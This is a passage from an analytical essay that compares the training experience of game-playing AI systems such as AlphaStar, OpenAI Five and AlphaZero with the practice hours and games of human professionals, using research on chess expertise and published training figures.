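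The 45,000 years also include play under settings that OpenAI later improved. OpenAI started a second run from scratch with the final settings, and it needed only about a fifth of the compute to surpass the version that had beaten the champions.

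## Counting the play behind AlphaStar

DeepMind published a practice total only for the earlier of AlphaStar's two versions. The total for the later version, which reached the top league of human players, must be calculated by multiplying the training settings. Whose play to count is also less obvious than it was for OpenAI Five, because twelve agents trained together and all of them began by imitating people.

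### Why playing itself was not enough

Three units of the Protoss, one of StarCraft II's three races, show how plain self-play can go in circles. Immortals beat Stalkers, Stalkers can shoot down Void Rays, and Void Rays fly, so Immortals can't shoot them. Suppose an agent that builds Stalkers trains only against its latest self. It switches to Immortals to beat Stalkers, then to Void Rays to beat Immortals, then back to Stalkers to beat Void Rays. Each switch improves its play against its current opponent, but the agent ends up where it started. In its October 2019 post, DeepMind calls the underlying problem forgetting, which means that the agent loses the ability to beat opponents it no longer meets.

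Vinyals and colleagues measured forgetting in small experiments, with Protoss agents on one map and 10 billion training steps per agent, about a twentieth of the final run. An agent that trained only against itself still became strong, reaching an Elo rating of 1,519 on the team's internal scale, compared with 1,540 for one that also played its past versions. But it did much worse against its own past versions. Averaged over training, it won only 46% of its games against the past version that was hardest for it to beat, while the other agent won 71%.

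An agent that learns by self-play also has to come across a strategy before it can improve it. In *StarCraft II* (2017), the paper that introduced the game as a research environment, Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues reported that standard reinforcement learning agents reached novice level on small practice scenarios but made no significant progress on the full game. Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020) give an example of what an agent has to discover in *TStarBot-X*, which describes a rival program from the Chinese company Tencent. To train a unit called the Hydralisk, a player needs a Hydralisk Den, which requires a Lair, which requires upgrading a Hatchery. A person can read this in the official instructions and check it in a few practice matches, but an agent has to find the sequence by chance. If a plan takes ten correct choices and the agent has a one-in-ten chance of making each, it will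 complete the plan on average once in 10 billion games.

An agent plays worse when it has only partly learned a new strategy. One that fights well with ground units will lose more often when it first builds aircraft and uses them badly, so training steers it away from aircraft before it has learned to use them well.

### The league

DeepMind built a league to keep self-play from going in circles. The league trained twelve agents, each of which regularly added a copy of itself that no longer learned but could serve as an opponent. These copies were called players, and the league had created almost 900 of them by the end. The agents came in three types, which differed mainly in whom they played.

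| Agent type | Number | Opponents | Adds a frozen copy | Goes back to imitating people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | 3, one per race | Current main agents (35% of games), all past players (50%), old main agents it can no longer beat and past main exploiters (15%) | Every 2 billion steps | Never |
| Main exploiter | 3 | Current main agents; if it is winning under 20% of games, their older copies half the time | After beating all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | After every copy |
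| League exploiter | 6 | All past players | After beating every player in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps | After a quarter of its copies |

An agent doesn't pick past players evenly, because it would waste most of its games on opponents it already beats. The chance of drawing opponent B is

f(x_B) / Σ f(x_C)

where x_B is the share of games the agent wins against B, and the sum runs over all the candidates C. The usual choice of f is (1 − x)^p, and a larger p tilts the draw further towards difficult opponents. Suppose p is 2 and an agent wins 90%, 50% and 20% of its games against three past players. The weights are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.64, so it meets the easy opponent in 1% of games, the even one in 28% and the hard one in 71%. An opponent it always beats never comes up. A rare but deadly counter-strategy therefore gets plenty of attention, where an even draw might bury it among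 hundreds of harmless opponents.

An agent also learns little from playing only far stronger opponents. Main exploiters and struggling main agents use x(1 − x) instead, which favours opponents of about their own strength. With this weighting, the same three players would come up in 18%, 50% and 32% of games.

DeepMind compares the exploiters to a friend who helps a player train by using one strategy against them. If a sneaky early attack beats the current main agents, a main exploiter can use it in every game, even if it would do badly against anyone else, and the main agents then have to learn to stop it. In the small experiments, adding main exploiters raised the main agents' rating from 1,540 to 1,693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824.

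Main agents seem to have rarely formed circles among themselves. Vinyals and colleagues looked at the final league's Protoss players and counted circles of three, in which each player beat the next at least 70% of the time. About 3 million circles included at least one exploiter, and only about 200 consisted entirely of main agents. Main agents were a minority of the players, but their smaller number doesn't come close to explaining that difference.

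A league needs a great deal of play to work. Han and colleagues rebuilt AlphaStar's league for a single race, with about 1/73 of the original's supply of new play. Within a few days their main agent settled on one of two early attacks, and the league produced few strategies. They got a strong program only after adding, among other things, hand-written rules about how the game works and exploiters trained on particular human strategies, so human knowledge made up for some of the missing play.

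### A head start from human players

AlphaStar got past the exploration problem by copying people. Blizzard had released replays, which are recordings of anonymous online games, and DeepMind used 971,000 replays of games by players in the top 22%. The network predicted a player's next action from what that player could see at each moment, and training raised the probability of the action the player took. A second round of training used only 16,000 wins by players rated above 6,200 MMR. Before any self-play, the resulting agents were on average better than 84% of ranked players.

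DeepMind kept using human play in training after that. Each agent was penalized whenever its action probabilities drifted from those of the imitator. In some games, main agents were also rewarded for following the strategy of a randomly chosen human game, described by its first 20 buildings and units and by what the player had built overall.

Vinyals and colleagues removed these uses of human data to measure how much each one helped. The experiments used the same small set-up as before, and a bot that does nothing is rated 0.

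| Agent | Elo |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning without human data | 149 |
| Built-in "very easy" bot | 418 |
| Built-in "elite" bot | 603 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 1,020 |
| The same, with the penalty for drifting from human play | 1,400 |
| The same, with the reward for following human strategies as well | 1,540 |

Without human data, the agent finished well below the easiest bot in the game. Reinforcement learning that started from the imitator added only 84 points. The penalty for departing from human play, applied throughout training, added another 380, which was most of the benefit of human data beyond imitation.

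The agent without human data was trained for only 10 billion steps, or roughly 60 to 120 game-years by the method used below. The experiment doesn't show that it would have stayed that weak over a full run, though DeepMind thought there would be "almost no chance" of finding successful strategies without some prior knowledge.

Imitation alone produces a much weaker agent than the final AlphaStar. Mathieu, Ozair and colleagues (2023), in *AlphaStar Unplugged*, trained several agents on 1.4 million replays with no practice games. Their best agent reached 1,578 on a scale where one of the stronger built-in bots is rated 1,000 and the final AlphaStar 2,968.

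Human data is less valuable in some games. *AlphaDefect* (2026) describes a program for the card game Slay the Spire 2 that started some of its practice from situations in people's games, then continued with its own policy. The human data made its strategies more varied but not significantly stronger.

### Two versions and one published total

DeepMind's January 2019 post gave the familiar figure of up to 200 game-years per agent, which covers a 14-day run. The program from that run played only Protoss against Protoss, on a single map. The version that Vinyals and colleagues described in *Nature* that autumn came from a separate, much larger run.

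| | January 2019 version | *Nature* version |
|---|---|---|
| Training time | 14 days | 44 days |
| TPUs per agent | 16 | 32 |
| Races | Protoss only | All three |
| Play per agent | Up to 200 game-years (published) | About 1,100 to 2,200 game-years (estimated) |

Press reports mixed the two up. HotHardware's *DeepMind's AlphaStar AI Achieves StarCraft II Grandmaster* equates 44 days of training with about 200 years of human play. The Register's *Thought you were good at StarCraft?* (2019) was more careful, referring to millions of games and experience "longer than a human lifetime". Neither the main text of the *Nature* paper nor DeepMind's October post gives a total in years.

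Even for the January version, the 200-year figure may leave out some practice. According to the October post, one change was that the new league started only from agents trained by imitation, "rather than from previously trained agents from past experiments". This suggests that the January agents had built on some earlier training.

### Estimating the 44-day run

The following total is an unofficial estimate, calculated from the rates in the *Nature* paper:

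1. The system trained each agent on about 50,000 steps a second. Over 44 days, that comes to 190 billion steps.
2. At each step the agent looks at the game, acts, and decides how long to wait before looking again. The wait averaged 0.37 seconds, so 190 billion steps cover about 70 billion seconds of play, or 2,200 years.
3. Training used each stretch of play twice. If the 50,000 steps include the repeats, only half of them were new, and the total falls to 1,100 years.

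Each agent therefore played about 1,100 to 2,200 game-years, five to eleven times the published figure for January. Together, the twelve agents played between 13,000 and 27,000 game-years.

The lower end looks more likely. Han and colleagues also read the 50,000 as including repeats, and calculated that each chip core processed 390 steps a second but received only 195 new ones. The January figure of 200 years also supports the lower end. Scaled up for the longer run and twice as many chips, it gives about 1,260 years, assuming that the amount of play grew in proportion.

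The average rate was probably about a tenth lower than 50,000 steps a second. At 50,000, the rules for adding frozen copies would have produced about 1,000 players, but the league had just under 900. The figure of 0.37 seconds could be too low. The human replays that Mathieu and colleagues used contain an action about every 0.53 seconds, and agents that began by imitating people may have had a similar pace early on. If they had kept that pace throughout, the range would rise to about 1,600 to 3,200 years.

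At ten minutes a game, 1,100 years of play is about 58 million games, somewhat more than AlphaZero played in its chess run. Partway through training, after 27 days and about 700 to 1,400 game-years each, the main agents already rated within the top 0.5% of players.

AlphaStar would probably have needed more play without techniques for learning more from each game. OpenAI found that reusing old play slowed its training, but AlphaStar's learning method corrects for changes in the policy since the agent played the game. During training, the value estimate also used what the opponent could see, which made it much more accurate about who was winning. In a test against fixed opponents, adding this information raised the agent's average win rate from 22% to 82%.

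The total also reflects how DeepMind ran the league. Huang, Wu and colleagues at Tencent rebuilt the league in *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* and found that its exploiters gradually lost the ability to trouble the main agent. They suggest that exploring freely becomes less useful as the opponent gets stronger. Their version gave many of the exploiters a particular strategy to try. It trained each agent on about a quarter as many steps as AlphaStar, and its main agent broke even or better in 20-game series against three professionals. It played only Protoss on one map, which is a smaller task, and like AlphaStar it started from human replays, about 121,000 of them.

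### One agent's practice or the whole league's

The experience of one main agent is the better comparison with a human professional's, because a professional's hours don't include those of sparring partners. Professionals also tend to specialise in one race, as each main agent did. The three main agents together had about 3,300 to 6,700 game-years of experience.

The exploiters' practice served only to improve the main agents, and the small experiments suggest that it helped a good deal. A count of the play needed to produce AlphaStar should therefore include the whole league. The human count should then also include the play of the practice partners and rivals who worked out the strategies a professional has to face.

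The league's total covers many more than twelve careers, because the exploiters kept starting over. A main exploiter went back to the imitator after at most 4 billion steps, which is about a day of training and 23 to 47 game-years, so it went through at least 40 or so short careers over the whole run. League exploiters started over about every two days on average, after roughly 50 to 90 game-years. Han and colleagues observe that this was enough for an exploiter to become competitive with the main agents, which never started over. However, an exploiter could rely on a narrow strategy, while a main agent had to cope with everything the league had found, which may account for much of its 1,100 years or more of play.

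### How to count borrowed human games

Mathieu and colleagues give an average game length of about 11 minutes, so 971,000 replays contain about 20 years of human play, or 40 years counting both players. Adding either number to an agent's own 1,100 to 2,200 years increases the total by less than 4%.

The experiment without human data shows that the replays were far more useful than that suggests. An agent trained on twenty years of recorded games ranked above 84% of players, while an agent that practised from scratch for 60 years or more remained below the easiest bot. The first agent may not have needed all twenty years, since Mathieu and colleagues found that training on a tenth of their replays gave nearly the same win rate against a built-in bot as training on the full set.

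The length of a replay understates the experience behind it, because the players had practised for years and learned from a community that had been working out strategies since the game came out. AlphaStar benefited from that practice without repeating it. This benefit can't be converted into game-years, so the clearest way to report AlphaStar's experience is to list the 20 years of other people's games separately from the 1,100 to 2,200 years it then played itself. Human careers present the same problem, because professionals also study other players' games.

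## Estimating the practice behind a top human player

AlphaStar's practice time could be calculated from DeepMind's training settings, but a human player's has to be estimated from indirect evidence. Databases and online accounts record some of a player's games, players can estimate how many hours they have practised, and biographies give the years between a first game and a title. Chess has the most evidence of each kind, because psychologists have used it to study expertise for more than fifty years.

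### Hours that players remember

The best-known estimate is a very rough guess from 1973, when the psychologists Herbert Simon and William Chase suggested that a chess master has spent 10,000 to 50,000 hours playing or studying. They put a class A player, two levels weaker, at 1,000 to 5,000 hours.

Gobet and Campitelli (2007), in *The Role of Domain-Specific Practice, Handedness and Starting Age in Chess*, estimated how much practice it takes to become a chess master by surveying 104 Argentinian players. The players reported, for each year, how many hours a week they had studied alone and how many they had practised with others, including tournament games. The researchers multiplied these weekly hours by 52 and added up the years. They used old rating lists to find when 34 of the players had first reached 2200, the level of a master. These 34 had needed 11,053 hours on average, with a range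 from 3,016 to 23,608. Some other players had practised for more than 25,000 hours without reaching 2200.

A master is still a long way from the top. Grandmasters usually have ratings above 2500, and by the Elo formula a 300-point lead gives an expected score of 85%. The reported hours rise steeply with each title:

| Argentinian players | Hours alone | Hours with others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
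| No international rating | 3,744 | 4,557 | 8,303 |
| International rating, no title | 4,567 | 7,101 | 11,715 |
| FIDE masters (usually above 2300) | 8,012 | 11,605 | 19,618 |
| International masters (usually above 2400) | 10,602 | 17,326 | 27,929 |

These averages run up to the date of the survey, so they include practice after a player gained the title. Three grandmasters took part, but none answered the questions about hours.

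In *The role of deliberate practice in chess expertise* (2005), Charness, Tuffiash and colleagues asked two samples of 229 and 180 tournament players to estimate how often and for how long they had done various chess activities. Grandmasters reported about 5,000 hours of serious study alone in their first ten years of serious play, nearly five times as much as intermediate players. This figure excludes tournaments, casual games and everything after the first decade.

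*The Impact of Domain-Specific Experience on Chess Skill* (Burgoyne, Nye and colleagues, 2019) reanalysed data on the 377 players from both samples whose peak rating was on record. Converting the logarithms in its tables back to hours shows that the typical player had spent about 2,600 hours on serious study and 2,800 on tournament games before peaking at around 2090. Study time again varied widely, with about two-thirds of players probably between 800 and 8,300 hours.

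Popular accounts sometimes quote a much lower minimum. Jarrett (2014), in *Exploding the 10,000 hours myth*, reports that grandmasters in one study had practised for between 832 and 24,284 hours. Econlib's *your big doubts* (2014) quotes the passage behind this, in which David Hambrick and colleagues use Gobet and Campitelli's data on 16 masters rated 2200 or more. These masters averaged 10,530 hours, which is close to what the international masters reported for study alone and far below the international masters' total. The 832 hours therefore probably exclude all tournament games and sessions with other players.

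### What memory and dropouts do to the figures

A forty-year-old filling in a practice survey has to remember how many hours a week they practised at eleven. An error of two hours a week over twenty years changes the total by about 2,000 hours, and multiplying weekly hours by 52 assumes no holidays. Gobet and Campitelli accept that recall is unreliable, but point out that surveys on three continents found similar correlations between solitary study and skill, from 0.42 to 0.60. This is only partly reassuring, because if every player overestimated by half, all the totals would be wrong but the correlation would stay the same.

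The measured link between practice and skill seems to depend on how practice is recorded. *Deliberate Practice and Performance in Music, Games, Sports, Education, and Professions* (Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald, 2014) pooled 88 studies, with 11,135 participants, that compared people's skill with their accumulated deliberate practice, meaning activities designed to improve performance. Practice explained 20% of the variance in skill in studies that used interviews, 12% in those that used questionnaires, and 5% in those that logged practice as it happened. Strong players may assume that they must have worked hard and so overestimate their past practice. But the logged studies may also have covered different activities, so the comparison doesn't prove that faulty memory caused the difference.

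Practice explained 26% of the variance in games, 21% in music and 18% in sports. Peak ratings in Burgoyne and colleagues' sample had a standard deviation of 267 points, which is the typical error from guessing the average for everyone. Guessing from hours of practice would reduce that error only to 267 × √(1 − 0.26), or about 230. A rating is an equally poor guide to hours, so nobody can work out a grandmaster's practice from their strength. The 26% describes differences among people who had nearly all practised a good deal, so it doesn't mean that practice supplies only a quarter of a player's skill. All 34 Argentinian masters needed at least 3,000 hours to reach that level.

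Surveys at clubs and tournaments also miss the people who gave up. Of the 3,471 players who joined the international rating list between July 1985 and July 1989, half had played no more than 109 rated games by 2006, while the median for those who became grandmasters was about 1,000. Some of the players who left might have needed 40,000 hours of practice to become masters, and others might never have managed it. The average practice time of those who succeeded is therefore too low as an estimate of what an ordinary person would need, though it is a fairer guide to what a successful player did. *Chess databases as a research vehicle in psychology* (Vaci and Bilalić, 2016) describes a German database of more than 130,000 players that partly remedies this by including people who play only as a hobby.

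### Years from first game to title

The dates in a player's career are easier to check than the hours of practice. Simon and Chase thought that nobody became a grandmaster without about a decade of intense commitment, and Bobby Fischer came close to that, achieving his first grandmaster result nine years after he started playing. Gobet and Campitelli cite a faster case, Magnus Carlsen, later world champion, who played his first tournament at eight and a half and became a grandmaster at 13 years and 3 months. Even six hours of practice a day over that period would total only about 10,500 hours. Judit Polgar, who began intensive practice at four, became a grandmaster at 15. She and her sisters reportedly studied for five to ten hours a day, which would total 20,000 to 40,000 hours.

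Converting a player's years of chess into hours requires a guess about how much they practised each day, and childhood years may contain little practice. Nikolai Krogius found that grandmasters and international masters who started at about six and a half took 16 years to reach their first grandmaster result, while those who started at about thirteen and a half took 12.

The international rating list gives a shorter time to become a grandmaster because it leaves out earlier practice. Players who joined it between 1985 and 2006 and earned the title took a median of 7.5 years and 390 rated games, but most were already strong when they joined. Future world champions also have to keep improving after they become grandmasters. Child prodigies can be a misleading guide to the practice required. Gullich, Barth and colleagues (2025) reviewed research on more than 34,000 top adult performers, including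 the best chess players, and Scientific American's *Here’s how much practice you need to become the best* reports that the most promising children rarely reached the top of their field as adults, though Carlsen did.

### Games on record

Counting games avoids relying on memory, but the count depends heavily on the source. The page *Hikaru Nakamura* on the database site chessgames.com lists 3,902 games by the American grandmaster between 1995 and 2025. Of these, 2,346 are blitz, rapid, exhibition or similar games, which leaves 1,556 slow ones, or about 50 a year. His account on the online playing site Chess.com has more than 57,000 games.

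The former world champion Vladimir Kramnik questioned a claim that Nakamura had played 50,000 three-minute games there. In *Kramnik's assertions*, the blogger caleb-courtney concluded that 50,000 was probably the total for every kind of game. About 34,000 were blitz, and 30,388 of those were three-minute games. A game with three minutes a side lasts six minutes at most, so these come to at most about 3,000 hours. Counting them as four-hour tournament games would give more than 120,000 hours, or nearly 14 years of nonstop play.

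Fast games still have some value as practice. Among the Argentinian players, ratings in five-minute chess correlated at 0.83 with ratings in slow chess. But playing many fast games isn't enough to make someone a master. *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess* (2020) used hundreds of players with more than 20,000 games each on Lichess, another playing site. *Detecting Individual Decision-Making Style* (2022) defined a group of Lichess players with over 40,000 blitz games and an average rating between 1000 and 2000. At ten minutes a game, 40,000 games take about 6,700 hours, more than twice the practice time the fastest Argentinian master needed. The researchers deliberately chose players with modest ratings, so their sample doesn't show how common such players are.

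### Playing and studying

AlphaZero learned only from its own games and the searches it ran during them. A grandmaster also solves problems, replays masters' games, prepares openings and works with coaches, and may learn more from an hour of such study than from an hour of play.

Researchers disagree about how much serious study contributes to chess skill compared with other kinds of practice. Charness and colleagues found that serious solitary study predicted skill better than tournament play or lessons, while in Gobet and Campitelli's data, practice with others was the better predictor. Robert Howard reported that study had a surprisingly small effect, but Ericsson and Moxley (2012) disputed this in *A Critique of Howard's Argument for Innate Limits in Chess Performance*.

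*Not All Practice Is Created Equal* (2026) uses time-stamped records of 44,213 Chess.com players instead of relying on recall. The players spent more than 90% of their time on games, but an hour of study-type practice was associated with 3.61 times as much rating improvement as an hour of play. At that rate, the 5,000 hours of study that grandmasters reported for their first decade would be worth about 18,000 hours of games. This conversion is doubtful because the paper followed ordinary users and didn't assign anyone to study. People who choose to solve puzzles may also be more determined, and the site can't record study from books.

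Replaying a master's game resembles AlphaStar's use of replays, since the student learns from someone else's practice. A grandmaster who spent 2,500 hours replaying games at ten minutes each would see 15,000 games, perhaps ten times the number of slow games they play themselves.

Chess players also learn from computers. Two-thirds of the Argentinian players already used chess programs, but those programs relied on evaluation rules written by people. Since AlphaZero appeared in 2017, players have also trained with engines that learned by self-play, such as the open-source Leela Chess Zero. A young grandmaster today therefore picks up ideas that a machine needed millions of games to find, so careers that peaked before 2017 are better evidence of how much a person can learn from human experience alone.

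### One grandmaster's total

The following unofficial estimate covers a hypothetical grandmaster's practice from the start of serious play, assuming four hours per slow game and six minutes per fast game.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of serious chess | 20 | 25 | 30 |
| Slow games a year | 40 | 60 | 80 |
| Fast games a week | 10 | 40 | 120 |
| Hours of study a year | 500 | 1,000 | 1,500 |
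| **Slow games in all** | 800 | 1,500 | 2,400 |
| **Fast games in all** | 10,400 | 52,000 | 187,200 |
| **Hours of play** | 4,200 | 11,200 | 28,300 |
| **Hours of study** | 10,000 | 25,000 | 45,000 |
| **Total hours** | 14,000 | 36,000 | 73,000 |

The estimate for slow games is consistent with Nakamura's roughly 50 a year. The low figure for study is the rate Charness and colleagues found for grandmasters' first decade, and it covers only solitary study. For fast games, the Argentinian international masters reported an average of about 13 a week and the three grandmasters 122. One or two people must account for most of the grandmasters' average, since its standard deviation is 157, but Nakamura's account shows that a player can keep up about 100 a week for years.

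In the middle case the grandmaster practises for about 1,450 hours a year. The Argentinian international masters practised at nearly the same rate if their 27,929 hours run from age ten, when they became serious, to their average age of 29. The high case requires 47 hours a week for thirty years, starting in childhood, which few people can have done.

The estimated number of games ranges from about 11,000 to 190,000, with a middle estimate of 53,500, and almost all of that range comes from fast games. With everything else at its middle value, raising fast games from 10 to 120 a week raises the total from 14,500 to 157,500. Slow games make up about 7% of all games in the low case and less than 3% in the other two. Hours vary less, by a factor of five, and study accounts for about three-fifths of the difference. A comparison in games therefore depends mostly on how many fast games someone played,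 which often went unrecorded before the internet, while a comparison in hours depends mostly on whether it includes study.

### Go, Dota 2 and StarCraft II

In a 2017 paper on building machines that learn as people do, Brenden Lake and colleagues guessed that Lee Sedol had played around 50,000 games of Go in his life. That is close to the middle case for chess. If he started at five, he averaged about five games a day until he played AlphaGo at 33. At the four-hour pace of that match, five games would take 20 hours, so most of his games must have been faster.

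Greg Brockman of OpenAI put the practice of a Dota 2 professional at 12,000 to 20,000 hours. Clayton's *OpenAI bots played 180 years of Dota 2 a day* gives the upper figure as the time it can take to become professionally skilled. When Brockman spoke in June 2018, Dota 2 had been out for about five years, so 12,000 hours would mean six and a half hours a day and 20,000 would mean eleven. The upper figure is believable only for someone who had also played the test version or the original Dota, which Dota 2 follows closely. At 45 minutes a game, 12,000 to 20,000 hours would make 16,000 to 27,000 games, but professionals also watch recordings and discuss tactics, so the real number of games is probably lower.

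StarCraft II came out in 2010, and AlphaStar first played professionals in December 2018. Someone who practised four to eight hours a day, 300 days a year, for those eight years would have 9,600 to 19,200 hours of practice. If they spent half that time in ten-minute games, they would have played about 29,000 to 58,000 games. Both ranges are rough because they rest on assumed hours, and they leave out the original StarCraft of 1998, on which many of the older professionals learned the basics.

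## Setting machine and human experience side by side

OpenAI Five practised Dota 2 for the equivalent of 20,000 to 33,000 professional careers. The ratios for AlphaZero and AlphaStar are lower, mostly between a few hundred and a few thousand, and the chess ratio depends heavily on the unit of measurement. The table below gives unofficial ratios of each program's practice to a professional's in the same game, based on the estimates in the previous sections.

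| | Games | Hours at human speed | Moves or decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, chess | 44 million | 7–176 million | 3.5 billion |
| Chess grandmaster | 11,000–190,000 | 14,000–73,000 | 0.44–7.6 million |
| *Ratio* | 230–4,000 | 100–13,000 | 460–8,000 |
| OpenAI Five | 525 million | 394 million | 10.5 trillion per hero |
| Dota 2 professional | 16,000–27,000 | 12,000–20,000 | no matching count |
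| *Ratio* | 20,000–33,000 | 20,000–33,000 | – |
| AlphaStar, one main agent | 58–116 million | 9.6–19 million | 95–190 billion |
| StarCraft II professional | 29,000–58,000 | 9,600–19,200 | 33–65 million |
| *Ratio* | 1,000–4,000 | 500–2,000 | 1,500–5,800 |

The low end of each ratio compares the program's smallest count with the busiest human career, and the high end compares its largest count with the least busy one. The human hours include study. AlphaZero's hours are based on games lasting from ten minutes to four hours. The chess ratio is twice as high for moves as for games because a person chooses only half the moves in a game, while AlphaZero chose them all. The StarCraft II professional's move count is based on one action every 0.53 seconds, the average in a large set of human replays. Professionals probably act faster, which would lower that ratio.

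The systems behind these ratios also reached different levels of play. AlphaZero became far stronger than any human player. AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of the roughly 90,000 ranked players on the European server, according to Vinyals and colleagues, so about 180 people could have ranked above it.

### Dota 2 in hours

Hours are the natural unit for a video game because the game's clock sets the pace for both people and programs. The 45,000 years that OpenAI reported come to 394 million hours. That is about 19,700 professional careers at Greg Brockman's upper estimate of 20,000 hours each, or about 32,900 at his lower estimate of 12,000. The number of games gives the same ratio because both game counts assume 45 minutes a game. Decisions are a poor unit because OpenAI Five picks an action 7.5 times a second, even when a person would just let the hero keep walking.

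If the professional spent half their hours watching recordings and discussing tactics, OpenAI Five played 40,000 to 66,000 times as much.

OpenAI's second run used the final settings from the start and needed much less play. Berner and colleagues describe about 56,000 successive versions of that program, with 32 adjustments per version and 983,040 moments of play per adjustment. At 7.5 moments a second, that is at most 7,400 years of play, or 3,300 to 5,400 careers. The second program beat the first in more than 98% of games. The smaller ratio is a better guide to how much practice the method needs once people know the right settings, though OpenAI needed the longer run to find them.

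### Chess in games and in hours

The middle estimate for a grandmaster is 53,500 games, so AlphaZero played about 820 times as many. Measured in hours, at four hours a game, the ratio is about 4,900 (176 million hours against 36,000). The two ratios differ by a factor of six for two reasons that pull in opposite directions:

- Nearly all of the grandmaster's games are fast ones, so the average game lasts under 13 minutes. Charging AlphaZero four hours a game makes each of its games 19 times as long, which raises the ratio from 820 to about 15,700.
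- The grandmaster also studies for 25,000 hours, on top of 11,200 hours of play. Counting the study brings the ratio down to 4,900.

If AlphaZero's games took as long as the grandmaster's average game, the ratio in hours would be only about 260. Any assumed game length is arbitrary for a program that spent 40 milliseconds on each practice move, so games are the better unit for chess, although a six-minute game then counts as much as a four-hour one. Counting only the grandmaster's 1,500 slow games would raise the ratio of games to about 29,000.

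Counting every game seems fairer, since AlphaZero's practice games were also quick compared with its match games. A reasonable single figure for chess is therefore about 800, with a range from 230 to 4,000.

### Comparisons other people have published

The best-known comparison is in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016), where Lake, Ullman and colleagues set "100 million or more" games of Go by AlphaGo against about 50,000 by Lee Sedol, a ratio of at least 2,000. The AlphaGo figure is a total over several rounds of training. In each round before the match, DeepMind trained AlphaGo on 30 million games against itself, using stronger versions each time. AlphaGo had also studied 160,000 games by human experts, about three times as many as Lee had played. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey of AI researchers, repeats the figures of 100 million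 and 50,000.

In Axios, the computer scientist Pedro Domingos called AlphaGo Zero's roughly 5 million games "vastly more" than Lee had played to become champion. He gave no number for Lee, but if Lee had played 50,000, the ratio would be about 100. After about 2.5 million games, AlphaGo Zero overtook the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee, which would lower the ratio to 50. Published ratios for Go programs of similar strength or better therefore range from 50 to 2,000, depending on the training run and where the count stops.

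Oriol Vinyals of DeepMind gave a much lower figure for AlphaStar than the one in the table. In Rock Paper Shotgun's *We spoke to Google about their AI that can play at StarCraft*, he estimated that it had played for the equivalent of roughly 200 human years, or only 90 to 180 careers. His estimate agrees with the figure DeepMind had published for the smaller January version, but it is hard to reconcile with the later paper. Each agent had 16,000 matches running at once for 44 days, which would make about 1,900 years at normal speed. To produce only 200 years, the matches would have had to run at about a tenth of normal speed.

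Lake and colleagues also compared people with a program called DQN on the Atari game Frostbite, in which the player builds an igloo by jumping between ice floes. DQN trained for 924 hours, almost 500 times as long as the roughly two hours a professional games tester had. Yet the program scored less than 10% of what the tester did, so the ratio understates the gap between them. Two of the researchers watched two minutes of expert play on video and then matched the tester's score after at most 20 minutes of practice. This was an informal test on two people, but it shows how much a person can learn from briefly watching an expert.

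### What people know before they start

A person who starts a video game can already see, speak and predict how objects fall, and a count of practice hours leaves out the time spent learning these skills. *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) measured how much such knowledge helps by altering a game so that players could not use it.

Researchers built a simple game in which a character climbs ladders, avoids spikes and an enemy, picks up a key and opens a door. Players got no instructions beyond the arrow keys. The researchers recruited 120 new people online for each version. The versions differed only in how the game looked or responded, and the shortest route to the door stayed the same.

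| Version of the game | Average time to finish |
|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 minutes |
| Ladders that need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 minutes |
| Objects replaced by plain blocks | 4.3 minutes |
| Misleading objects, such as coins in place of enemies | 6.1 minutes |
| Objects hidden among identical decoy blocks | 7.7 minutes |
| All these visual cues about objects removed | 20 minutes |

In the last version, players also died 40 times on average instead of 3.3 and wandered almost at random. So many gave up that the researchers raised the pay from $1 to $2.25. The true slowdown may be more than elevenfold, because the people who gave up would probably have taken longer.

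Players also kept much of their knowledge in that version, such as that things fall, that the left arrow moves a character left, and that a game has a goal. Rotating gravity or reversing the keys in the original game each raised the time to about three minutes. The researchers then made a version with reversed gravity, scrambled keys and no visual cues. They found it extremely hard to finish themselves, even after playing an earlier version hundreds of times.

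The full game was too hard for the learning programs of the time, so the direct comparison with a machine uses a smaller game. People finished it in about 3,000 key presses, or 6,500 when new artwork removed the familiar cues. A reinforcement learning program needed about 4 million either way. Removing the cues cut the ratio of machine to human key presses from about 1,300 to about 600, so knowing what ladders and fire look like accounted for about half of the gap.

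That remainder doesn't measure only a difference in learning ability, because people still had all their other knowledge. The program's average also leaves out any training runs that failed, which makes the program look better than it was. The experiment shows that prior knowledge can make a two- to elevenfold difference within a few minutes of play. It doesn't show how much that knowledge helps a professional after 12,000 hours, or how much prior knowledge helps in chess, where knowing about spikes and ladders is no use.

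Prior knowledge can also mislead. In another small game, players saw a princess, assumed she was the goal and went straight to her. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward, because it found prizes hidden in the empty space.

### What the programs received for nothing

Silver and colleagues report that they gave AlphaZero the exact rules, along with inputs that tracked details such as the right to castle and repeated positions. People also learn the rules from somebody else, usually in an afternoon, so this help isn't obviously unfair. But AlphaZero could apply the rules without error 800 times a move. Counting searched positions on both sides would widen the gap in experience no more than eightfold in slow games, even if a grandmaster considers only a hundred positions per decision. The gap would widen more in fast games, where a person has less than five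 seconds a move. The published runs don't show how many extra games AlphaZero would have needed to work out the rules for itself.

OpenAI Five's largest built-in advantage was its hand-made reward. Some of its terms resemble a coach's instructions, such as a penalty for every second a hero spends in the wrong part of the map. If training without this reward were ten times slower, as it was for OpenAI's one-on-one bot, OpenAI Five would have needed the equivalent of 200,000 to 330,000 human careers.

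Hours of play also understate OpenAI Five's practice, because it learned from all ten heroes in most games and from five when it played an older version of itself. Counting hours per hero would make the ratio about nine times larger.

OpenAI Five and AlphaStar also didn't have to learn to see, because both read the game's data directly. This matters when people argue that a human's years of visual experience should count as practice.

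### Would a fair accounting close the gap?

Canaan, Salge and colleagues (2019), in *Leveling the Playing Field*, argue that no comparison between people and game programs can be completely fair. They list seven ways a contest can be unfair, including differences in experience, knowledge of the game that others have recorded, and common sense. To be fair in all seven, the machine would have to be essentially a flesh-and-blood human. They are right that no single number can be fair in every respect, but we can still ask how far each correction could shrink the ratio.

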